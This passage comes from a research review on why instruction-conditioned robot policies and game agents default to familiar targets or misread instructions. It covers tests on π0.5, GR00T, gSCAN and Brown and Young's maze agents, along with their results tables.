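Part of the gain could be due to chance. An arm that ignores its instruction may still reach for an object, and it will hit the right one more often when there are fewer objects in the scene. Running the emptied scenes with no instruction would show how much this matters. Chance alone is unlikely to get π0 to 92.7%, though, and there is separate evidence that the new instructions influenced π0.5.

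Maps of where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials show that its grasps clustered tightly on the training object when it was given the usual instruction. With no instruction, they still centred on that object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the training object and the requested one, so the new instruction did move some grasps away from the training object. Jiang and colleagues' probes, which recovered the requested object from inside π0.5 and GR00T, also suggest that both models encoded the request.

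OpenVLA-OFT's failures are harder to explain. Even with its usual target removed, it missed the requested object about two times out of three, so it may well have failed to interpret many of the instructions correctly.

On a real robot, Fang and colleagues repeated the three-cup design with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape but different labels. The training data had the same skew, with 20 demonstrations for Coke and one each for the others. π0.5 reached for the correct can in 19 of the 20 trials where the instruction named Sprite or Fanta, compared with only five of 20 for the outer cups.

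The skew alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the default is. One plausible reason for the difference is that π0.5 had learned the brands in earlier training, so "Sprite" was strong enough evidence to outweigh 20:1 odds. "Left" may have been much weaker evidence when all three cups looked alike. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A default can also be a sequence of actions. The same team trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for the apple alone, the robot frequently added the banana. When they asked for the banana first, it often started with the apple.

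### Scenes where swaps work

On LIBERO's Goal suite, robots usually complete the new task when their instruction is swapped for another. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested two trained versions of GR00T N1.7 from 200 starting states, replacing each state's original instruction with one for a different task in the suite. The robots completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials, and the original task in 0.5% and 0.0%. Jang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Xie and Alanwar, in which OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 97% of the time.

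The same model touched the requested object in under 5% of LIBERO-CF trials. The difference probably comes from how the suites pair scenes with tasks. All tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the policy needed the instruction during training to tell them apart. It rarely needed the instruction in the other suites. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) confirms from the task files that each task in the Object suite has its own scene, and that eight of the nine scenes in the Long suite have only one task.

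Fang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they removed OpenVLA-OFT's instructions at test time. Its success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0% on the Goal suite but only from 98.4% to 98.2% on the Object suite.

Success on Goal swaps may still reflect a fairly shallow skill. The robot practised each swapped instruction in that same scene, so it only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart. Hou and Zhao wrote nine new tasks for Goal scenes, using objects and destinations already there. π0.5 completed 30.0% of trials on these tasks, compared with 97.0% on the original tasks.

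Across three LIBERO suites, they wrote 59 new tasks and sorted them by which part of the instruction they had changed:

| What changed | Trials | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 760 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 260 | 0% |
| Which of several similar objects to pick up | 100 | 11.0% |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 60 | 31.7% |

π0.5's overall score fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction.

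However, they counted only completed tasks. A robot that carries a bowl towards the stove and drops it gets the same score as one that puts the bowl on its usual plate. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot test with a cup and three possible goals, π0.5 often headed for the right goal but completed only two of ten trials for each of the less practised goals. Some of the 260 failures could likewise be failures of skill.

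### Instructions that contain no feasible task

The robot from *LIBERO-PRO* that fetched salad dressing in response to random letters is a vivid example, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. In one test, they replaced object words in the instruction with random nouns such as "volcano" or "trophy". In the other, they replaced the entire instruction with a random sentence, built from templates such as "There is a … near the …". They then counted how often the robot completed the scene's original task. These are the results for π0.5:

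| Suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success for all four policies on every suite, so *LIBERO-PRO* goes too far in describing the robots' behaviour as unchanged by corrupted instructions. Still, π0.5 completed the usual task about two thirds of the time on Spatial and Object after receiving an unrelated sentence.

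The random-noun results are weaker evidence that robots ignore instructions than they appear to be. Jiang and colleagues replaced only those words in the LIBERO instructions that matched a list of 45 object words, and the list doesn't include "milk", "ketchup" or "stove". A robot told to put the milk in the basket might therefore get an instruction that mentions milk and a trophy, which still identifies the right object. "Turn on the stove" would not change at all.

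Models sometimes stuck to the usual task more often when asked for a different object than when given a random sentence. On the Object suite, GR00T completed the original task in 90.9% of trials when the instruction named another object in the scene, but in only 52.8% when it received a random sentence. LingBot-VA showed a similar gap, at 84.4% and 49.2%, while the two figures for π0.5 were close. This may be because a familiar sentence pattern helps trigger the scene's usual task, even when it names a different object.

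Jang and colleagues tested whether a robot will stay still when it has no task. They gave six trained policies an empty instruction on the Goal suite and ran 200 trials of each. Every robot moved in every trial. Five of the policies completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials, with π0.5 having the highest rate. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 trials.

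Each policy defaulted to certain tasks. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while one version of GR00T most often put it on top of the cabinet. Another version of GR00T tended to put the wine bottle on the rack or turn on the stove, although Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on exactly 20 demonstrations of each of the ten tasks. A policy can evidently have a default even when its fine-tuning data is balanced across tasks.

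The robots also acted on impossible requests. When Jang and colleagues told the two GR00T policies to do things like "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the policies moved every time and completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of trials. None of the six policies stayed still when the instruction began with "if no task is given do not move". For several of them, the added words only changed which unrequested task they did.

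Jang and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations. Each one begins with an instruction and ends when the operator finishes the task, and some teams also delete the moments when the robot stands still. As a result, the policy is never trained on an example in which the right response is to wait.

This also affects how to interpret a result from *LIBERO-PRO*. When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the robot reached for its usual spot and closed its gripper, which the paper calls "grasping the air". When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the robot took the soup. The robot could have done this because it had a strong bias towards the usual target, or because it had never learned to decline. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that declining is hard to learn. They fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when it received empty or meaningless instructions, and it stopped completing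 tasks in response to those, but it still completed some task in 66–70% of trials when asked for objects that weren't there.

### Objects in new places

The salad dressing example suggests that some robots may have a default place rather than a default object. Moving the object without changing the instruction can distinguish the two. *LIBERO-PRO* reports that success for π0 and an earlier OpenVLA model fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. For π0.5, the limit was about 0.4 units. The arms tended to head for the object's old position.

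Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of their six models then closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, on the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

Robots can cope much better with small shifts in the target's position. Ide and colleagues moved LIBERO-Object targets by 4 to 12 cm and kept only positions where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of these trials and X-VLA in 22.1%, although both scored about 98% on the standard positions.

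π0.5 managed this only when it looked at the scene again after every ten movements, or half a second. With its default setting of 50 movements between looks, its success fell to 40.2%. Some failures to reach a moved object therefore come from acting on an outdated view, whatever the robot has learned about the object's usual position.

An arm that keeps going to the usual object after the instruction changes may be going to a remembered place, since the object is still there. Fang and colleagues' removal test suggests that the object itself also matters, at least for some models, because the arm could go elsewhere once the object was taken away.

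### Robots with broader training

Almost all of these results come from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO or on a small set of real demonstrations. π0.5 had much broader training before fine-tuning, and it kept some of its wider abilities. In another of Fang and colleagues' real-robot scenes, it picked up a Rubik's cube in five of ten trials and a basketball in six of ten, although neither appeared in the fine-tuning data. In four of the five failures on the cube, it went for a familiar object instead.

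Narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities without affecting its standard score. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on demonstrations of single tasks. On one task, its success rate with objects in shifted positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, while its standard score stayed at 100%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own human demonstrations did less harm, with an average loss of 6.6 points. These tests moved objects rather than changing instructions, but they suggest that a fine-tuned policy may not behave like the broader model it came from.

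The best evidence from a broadly trained robot comes from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), by Physical Intelligence, the company that also developed π0 and π0.5. The company trained π0.7 on data from many kinds of robots, videos of people, web data, and both successful and failed attempts. During training, the model's input could include a general description of the task, detailed step-by-step instructions, notes on the quality of the attempt, and pictures of the next intermediate result.

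Ai and colleagues designed two tests in which the instruction contradicts a strong pattern in the training data. In that data, robots clearing tables put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub. In "Reverse Bussing", the user asks for the opposite. The data also includes robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the user asks the robot to put the food back in the fridge.

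π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests. It also followed instructions more reliably across 14 scenarios in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, each with a sequence of three to six instructions. A default this strong is therefore not an inevitable result of learning from demonstrations. But π0.7 differs from its predecessors in its data, its inputs and its architecture, so the comparison doesn't identify which change made the difference.

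In the fridge test, π0.7 also relied on a separate image-generating model. That model turned the instruction into a picture of what the scene should look like next, and π0.7 received the picture as part of its goal. Ai and colleagues describe these pictures as critical for success on this task. The instruction still determined what the robot did, but it worked best when converted into an image first.

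## Instructions that are misread rather than ignored

An agent can respond to its instruction and still go to the wrong object because it has attached the wrong meaning to the words. This can look like a preference for the default target, but giving the instruction more weight wouldn't help, since the agent would only go to the wrong object more reliably.

### Naming the coin

In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) added written instructions to three games designed by Langosco and colleagues. They tested InstructRL, an existing language-conditioned policy that learned by imitating expert players. Its inputs were the screen and the instruction, both encoded by a network pretrained on images and text.

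| Game | Instruction | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | "The goal is to collect the coin." | Coin always at the far right | Coin in a random place |
| Maze I | "Navigate a maze to collect the yellow cheese." | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Maze II | "Navigate a maze to collect the line." | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line |

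InstructRL often failed to collect the coin once it had moved, much like the original CoinRun agents, which had no instruction at all.

The instruction named the goal but didn't determine which goal the agent learned, because every CoinRun demonstration came with the same seven words. The training data therefore had no examples in which different words called for different behaviour. If the researchers had labelled every demonstration "go to the right-hand end" instead, the same policy would have fitted the data equally well. The pretrained encoder may have linked the word "coin" to pictures of coins, but the policy could fit the demonstrations without using that link.

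Kim and colleagues suggest that such an agent misreads its goal as reaching the end of the level. That would explain the behaviour, but so would the simpler possibility that the instruction had no effect on the agent, since it was always the same sentence.

### What the scores for new instructions hide

Two more tests also changed the instruction. In the first, Kim and colleagues replaced the coin with a blue gem in a random place and told the CoinRun agent to collect the blue gem. InstructRL scored 63.99%. In the second, called Maze III, they put a yellow gem, a red diagonal line and a red straight line in a maze and told the Maze II agent to reach the red diagonal line. It scored 21.21%.

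These scores are "expert-normalised": each is the agent's success rate divided by that of an expert trained on the test levels. An agent that matches the expert therefore scores 100%, even if the expert sometimes fails. The published averages and spreads are consistent with experts that succeeded about 99.5% of the time with the blue gem and 66% in Maze III. InstructRL's raw success rates would then be about 64% and 14%, respectively, though these are estimates from rounded figures.

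Getting 64% in CoinRun takes surprisingly little skill. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a policy that cycled randomly between three ways of moving right, and it hit a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels. A standard trained agent got 59.13%, and they attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Their setup differed from Kim and colleagues', so 55.50% is only a rough baseline for the blue gem. The gem was also the only thing to collect, so an agent could have gone for it without understanding the words "blue gem".

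In Maze III, an agent that picked one of the three objects at random and reached it as reliably as the expert would score 33%. InstructRL scored lower, but it was probably a weaker navigator than the expert. One of Kim and colleagues' own agents reached only 64% of expert level on the Maze II training levels. At that level of skill, random choice would score about 21% (a third of 64%), which is roughly InstructRL's result. The score doesn't show which wrong objects the agent reached, so we can't tell from it whether the agent misread "red diagonal line" or preferred another object.

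### A goal signal that changes as the agent moves

Kim and colleagues' own method turns the instruction into a number that the policy receives at every step. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and sentences in a shared space, where matching pairs lie close together. The reward for step t is the similarity between the current screen o_t and the instruction x:

r_t = cos( f_image(o_t), f_text(x) )

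The method works like this:

1. Calculate r_t for every step of every demonstration.
2. Label each step with R_t, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.
3. Train a policy π(a_t | o_≤t, R_t) to imitate the expert's actions given the screens so far and this sum.
4. At test time, start with a high target for R and update it with the reward from each new screen.

This signal, unlike the sentence, varies during training, so the policy can learn how to use it. Kim and colleagues also tried tuning CLIP on the demonstrations to make its rewards smoother and less sensitive to the background.

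| Test | InstructRL | Adaptive reward | Adaptive reward, tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue gem | 63.99% | 77.05% | 79.06% |
| Maze III | 21.21% | 33.33% | 38.38% |

Replacing the instruction with a sentence about a conference venue made the adaptive agents perform much worse, so they depended on the match between words and screen. Their improvement was limited, however, and with tuned CLIP they reached only 36.13% of expert level in Maze I and 40.95% in Maze II. In a simulated robot task with a cup in an unfamiliar part of the table, the method raised success from 20.37% to 50.93%, but only with tuned CLIP.

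A changing signal helped these agents more than a fixed picture of the goal. Kim and colleagues gave a version of InstructRL a picture of the goal at every step, taken from the test level. The adaptive agent, which had only a written instruction, beat it in all three games. Another agent, which used its distance from the goal picture as a changing reward, also beat it.

Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by asking a person. Their proprietary method, ACE, used unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could pick the correct one by comparing two example images. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

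### A single training goal without a default

An agent trained with only one goal can sometimes reach others. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion*, Jain and Ravanbakhsh (2024) trained a policy called Merlin to move a point across an open plane to a goal that was always at (0, 0). They generated paths by taking 50 random steps away from the goal, then trained the policy to follow those paths in reverse. When they gave the trained policy goals elsewhere on the plane, it moved the point toward those goals instead of (0, 0).

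Jain and Ravanbakhsh credit hindsight relabelling. At each point on a path, they trained the policy with either the final goal or any later point as its goal input, along with the number of steps needed to reach it. Because the goal input varied while the assigned goal stayed the same, the policy had to use the input to predict the next move. InstructRL had no comparable training with its instruction sentence. Relabelling can therefore protect against a default target, though it can also skew the training goals.

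Merlin's task was unusually easy to generalize, however, because it had no obstacles. Moving straight towards the goal coordinates works everywhere, so a policy that learns this rule near the centre can use it for any goal. Words don't have this structure, as learning where to go for "coin" doesn't tell an agent where to go for "gem". The evidence is also limited to plotted examples, without success rates.

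### Familiar words in a new combination

Even when instructions vary in training, some combinations of words may be missing. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, a test of how well networks handle such missing combinations. The network receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a six-by-six grid of coloured shapes, and must output the full sequence of moves. An answer counts only if every move is correct. After training on 367,933 demonstrations, the baseline network got 97.69% of ordinary test examples right.

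In one part of the test, the target was a red square, which had appeared in the training grids only as a background object. The network had walked to red circles and blue squares, so it had plenty of practice with both words. It got only 23.51% of these examples right, with a standard deviation of 21.82 points over three training runs.

Ruis and colleagues broke the results down by how the command described the red square. "Chance" is the score for walking to a random object. The last column gives results for the same network trained with extra examples made by recombining existing ones.

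| Description in the command | Chance | Baseline | With extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red square" | 16.67% | 8.48% | 97.95% |
| "small red square" | 8.33% | 13.09% | 78.64% |
| "big red square" | 8.33% | 11.03% | 77.88% |
| "square" | 50% | 52.92% | 95.09% |

The 8.48% for "red square" is about half the chance rate and varied by less than a percentage point between runs, so something was steering the network away from the right object. It may have failed to combine the two words and chosen an object that matched only one. Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, show an example in which the network's attention went to two small blue squares and it walked to one of them instead of the small red square it was supposed to find. They describe this as a common mistake when similar objects from training are present.

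Alternatively, the network may have learned that red squares are never targets, whatever the command. Some support for this comes from the extra examples, which included 83,887 cases with a red square as the target but no colour word in the command. Performance rose to 78.77% overall, so the network could combine "red" and "square" once it had practised walking to red squares. But the baseline reached red squares at about the chance rate when the command contained only the word "square" for the target, which counts against a general avoidance of them. That result varied widely between runs, so neither explanation is secure.

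Some errors did not come from choosing the wrong object. In 47% of the failed red-square episodes, the network's attention was mostly on the correct target.

Later models did much better. Gao and colleagues' network, which represents each object in relation to the others and to the command, got 80.31% on red squares. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports 99.25% for a Transformer with attention in both directions between the command and the grid. Without that two-way attention, the score fell to 32.39%.

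Qiu and colleagues then tested harder commands that identify an object by its position relative to another, such as a blue square north of a red circle. They added decoys that matched part of the description. Accuracy was 94.66% on ordinary examples but fell to 64.41% when red squares were held out of training as targets and reference objects. Two-way attention even hurt accuracy on some tests. Removing it raised accuracy from 59.29% to 86.34% for targets north of their reference object, a combination missing from training.

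*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) found that an agent can solve gSCAN without using many details of its instructions, so near-perfect scores there overstate how well a model combines words. It introduced a harder version that requires more of those details. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new combinations of geometric transformations, such as moving a shape and rotating it. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained on many small tasks of this kind, beat much larger language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Practice at combining transformations seems to matter here as well as model size.

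### Partial matches in robots

Robots also struggle with new combinations of objects and locations. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested SmolVLA after training it with each object in only three of five regions. When objects appeared in the other two regions, success fell from 44% to 0%, although the robot's ability to grasp any object fell much less. The robot may have been relying on remembered locations, so it didn't necessarily misread the instruction.

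The wrong choices in *InstructMove* (2026) look more like misreadings than ignored instructions. In 15 of the 18 cases where π0.5 failed to reach the right object, it lifted one that shared an obvious feature with the target, such as colour or shape. When the instruction asked for a yellow lemon, the robot went for a yellow lotion bottle. The benchmark includes similar objects by design, so some of these matches could be accidental. *APT* describes the same kind of error on a real robot, where π0.5 mistook a grape for an eggplant.

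Robots may misread some words more often because those words are rarer in training. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that its robot policy reliably followed instructions that identified an object by name, colour, position or shape. The policy was less consistent with size and worst with order, such as "the second from the left". Names and colours were the most common descriptions in its training data, while size and order were rare. Shape words were also rare, but the policy followed them reliably, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

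### How to tell a misreading from a preference

Both causes can send an agent to the same wrong object, but they predict different results when the test changes:

| Change to the test | If the agent prefers its usual target | If the agent misreads the request |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | It still goes to its usual target | Its choice may change with the wording |
| Change the other objects | It still goes to its usual target | It goes to whatever best fits its wrong reading |
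| Remove the usual target | It goes to the requested object, if it understood the words | It may still choose a wrong object |

Rewording instructions is a poor test on its own, because an agent that ignores them passes easily. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording barely affected robot policies, and that the policies tended to ignore instructions completely. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrases changed the success of an imitation policy called ACT by less than 1%, while π0.5's success on two-armed tasks fell by 63.6% relative to its usual rate. The researchers suspect that ACT ignored the words. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) points out that a paraphrase usually leaves the required movement unchanged, so a robot can succeed by repeating what it did in training. Repeating that movement fails if the instruction is instead swapped for one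 that requires a different movement.

The effect of rewording an instruction also depends on which words change. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that first converts its instruction into a set of codes, so researchers can check how it interpreted the instruction before it moves. Rewording the action rarely produced the wrong codes, but replacing an object's name with a looser synonym, such as "vessel" for a bowl, caused the most errors. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports the same pattern in small language-model agents.

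Robots vary widely in how well they cope with synonyms. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% when the researchers reworded an object's name and added information about its weight. The rewording caused most of the drop. π0.5 stayed within five points of its original score, which may be because it recognized the synonyms or because it could complete the tasks in those scenes without the words.

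A drop in success after rewording doesn't prove that the agent misread the instruction. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes a robot that still chose the intended object when the researchers replaced a landmark's name with a synonym, but completed the task less often. A control with a made-up word in the same position confirmed that the robot's choice depended on the synonym's meaning.

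Changing which object the instruction refers to gives clearer evidence. *CogACT2* (2026) introduces a set of tests that start from the same image, with two objects that differ in one feature, such as colour or size. The instruction determines which is the target and which is the distractor. A robot that takes the red block whatever the instruction has a preference, while one that confuses "big" with "small" should choose the wrong object under either instruction. For longer descriptions, *One Word, Different Action* (2026) first checks that the robot can follow each part on its own. If it can, a failure on the combined instruction can't be due to an unfamiliar word.

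Removing the usual target helps identify agents that understood the request but preferred something else. When Fang and colleagues did this, the results suggested that such a preference caused many of their robots' failures, though OpenVLA-OFT's remaining failures may have come from misreading the instructions.

These tests also need a baseline for accidental contact. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a maze agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to a visible one. It also helps to score the suspected alternative goal separately, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their maze agents. If an agent reaches neither the requested object nor any consistent alternative, it may be failing to navigate.

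## Preferences left over from earlier training

Jang and colleagues tested robots with an empty instruction, and one of them favoured certain tasks even though its fine-tuning data was balanced. Its preference must have come from something other than how often each task appeared in that data. Earlier training is one possible source. A network that has already learned to pursue some targets may keep a ranking of them, which would show whenever nothing tells the agent which one to choose.

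In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for such rankings in small maze agents, whose whole training history they could control.

### Two objects and no instruction

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees it as a colour image and can move up, down, left or right. During training, a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, is placed in a random free cell. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 on all other steps. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object.

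Three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) make 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal for another 3 million steps. This gave them 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes that each contained two objects. A new colour, green, and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Every agent did 100 runs with each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time. An agent's "preference" means only this set of rates.

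These agents have no goal input, and the 108 had never seen two objects in one maze during training, so they had never been rewarded for choosing one object over another. They might have wandered about, or chosen with no pattern from one pair to the next.

### One score per object

If an agent has a stable ranking, a single score for each object should be enough to predict its choices:

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

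Suppose the scores are 2 for a red cross, 1 for a red ring and 0 for a blue ring. With a gap of 1, the agent takes the higher-scoring object 73% of the time, so it takes the red cross over the red ring, and the red ring over the blue ring, at that rate. The gap between the red cross and the blue ring is 2, which raises the rate to 88%. No set of scores would fit an agent that had the first two preferences but usually took the blue ring over the red cross.

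Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would favour in the rest. On average, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers 298 agents, including some trained in mazes with an unrewarded "distractor" object. It excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

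The agents had fairly stable rankings, but this alone doesn't show that they had a fixed objective, since an agent that heads for whatever looks most like its training goal would also produce a stable ranking. The agents also didn't pursue everything they ranked. The average object scored below zero on a scale where reaching nothing scores zero. Agents whose training goals had included more colours and shapes pursued more of the test objects.

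These experiments show that training can leave a network with a ranking that nobody specified, but they can't show how a goal-conditioned agent would weigh an instruction against such a ranking. In that agent, the ranking would be part of the vision-only prior, and the instruction would have to outweigh it. A score gap of 2 corresponds to odds of 7.4:1. If the instruction and the ranking combined according to Bayes' rule, an instruction to fetch the blue ring would have to provide evidence stronger than 7.4:1 to make the blue ring the more likely choice.

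### What the first goal leaves behind

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape to find out which features mattered. Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

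The cross was the most salient feature, meaning agents learned to value it most readily. Black was the least salient, perhaps because the walls were also black. Earlier research found that convolutional networks, the type of image network these agents use, tend to favour shape over colour, though other types of network might not.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it had also come to value crosses. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents that had trained on the feature preferred it much more strongly than those that hadn't, even when it was absent from their second goal.

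The agent still preferred blue diamonds after three million steps of training on a different goal. But the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so this preference never reduced the agent's reward. Fine-tuning might weaken an old preference more if the old target were present and going to it counted as a mistake.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first could block learning about the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent had a stronger preference for red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did. An agent that already heads for red objects can reach the red cross without learning anything about its shape. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but it sometimes didn't drop at all if the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

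A similar effect, called blocking, occurs in animals. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young note that their model of the agents closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts blocking.

Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was in the second goal rather than the first. When the goals shared no features, reversing their order had no strong effect.

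### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. They call the method latent policy gradients. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's score is

V = φ · S w

Here φ describes the object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for every other feature. S is a table of weights. It sets how quickly each feature gains value, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. The method works like this:

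1. Give all ten entries of w the same starting value.
2. Calculate the score V of the first training goal. The simulated agent's chance of reaching that goal is σ(V).
3. Adjust w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that increases J = σ(V) + τ h(σ(V)). The entropy term h, weighted by a constant τ, favours some randomness and stops V from growing beyond 1/τ.
4. If there was another stage of training, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new goal, keeping w as the previous stage left it.
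5. For a test with objects A and B, predict that the agent reaches A first with probability e^(V_A) / (1 + e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)). The 1 represents reaching neither.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value to improve the fit.

Step 6 fits 57 numbers in total, which all 298 agents share. For a new agent, the model needs only its training history.

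The fitted τ was 0.698, so if each stage runs to completion, it brings the goal's score to about 1.4. In a simplified version where training on one feature has no effect on others, the goal's colour and shape divide the necessary increase in proportion to their salience. If all features are equally salient and start at zero, they end up with these values:

| Training goals | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
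|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For the agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, the diamond stage gives red and diamond a value of 0.7 each. The red cross then starts with a score of 0.7 because it is red, so the cross stage adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Cross ends up at 0.35, half the value it would have had without the diamond stage. Diamond stays at 0.7 because nothing in the cross stage lowers it. The agent would therefore slightly favour a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest training goal was a cross.

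Differences in salience change how much of the score goes to each feature. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. In the simplified version, about two thirds of a red cross's score would go to its shape, while more than half of a red diamond's would go to its colour. This matches the preferences of the two real agents trained on those goals.

Brown and Young measured the model's error with KL divergence, which is zero when predicted probabilities match the observed rates exactly. They compared the full model with simpler versions and with scores fitted directly to each agent's choices:

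| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Model that uses all stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The full model closes 79% of the gap between equal probabilities and directly fitted scores. Leaving out earlier training makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring its order makes almost no difference. Order effects therefore seem to explain only a small part of the variation in preferences, even if they are strong for some pairs of goals.

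The gap was wider when Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The full model's error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order. Both did much better than the version that uses only the last stage, which had an error of 0.264.

The model still makes mistakes. It correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 87.7% of pairs, but in only 79.0% when Brown and Young counted just the runs in which the agent reached an object. Both figures leave out near-ties. The evidence comes from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its colour and shape. This may not work for a goal like putting a bowl on a stove, where the parts matter in combination.

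### Frequency, order, salience and shared features

An agent's default target is often the most frequent training goal, but Brown and Young's agents had preferences without any such imbalance. Every stage lasted 3 million steps, so an agent trained on two different goals had practised both for equally long. Their experiment therefore can't show how strongly frequency affects preferences. Studies that varied frequency provide that evidence, such as the CoinRun and maze experiments with different shares of contrary levels.

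Frequency may still partly explain one finding. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had 6 million steps with red goals, but only 3 million with each shape. Its stronger preference for red could therefore come partly from extra practice. Frequency can't explain its weak preference for crosses, because the agent had as much practice with crosses as one trained only on the red cross.

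Separating the four causes takes a different comparison for each:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often each goal appears | The objects, with the goals mixed throughout training |
| Order | Which goal comes first | The goals and the length of each stage |
| Salience | Which object is the frequent or early goal | The counts and the order |
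| Shared features | Whether the first goal has a feature in common with the second | The second goal and the length of each stage |

The three white cups in the experiment looked the same, so colour and shape can't explain why the arm preferred the middle one. But the middle position might have been easier to learn. Training another copy of the model with the left cup as the usual target would show whether the arm defaults to the cup with the most demonstrations or to the middle cup.

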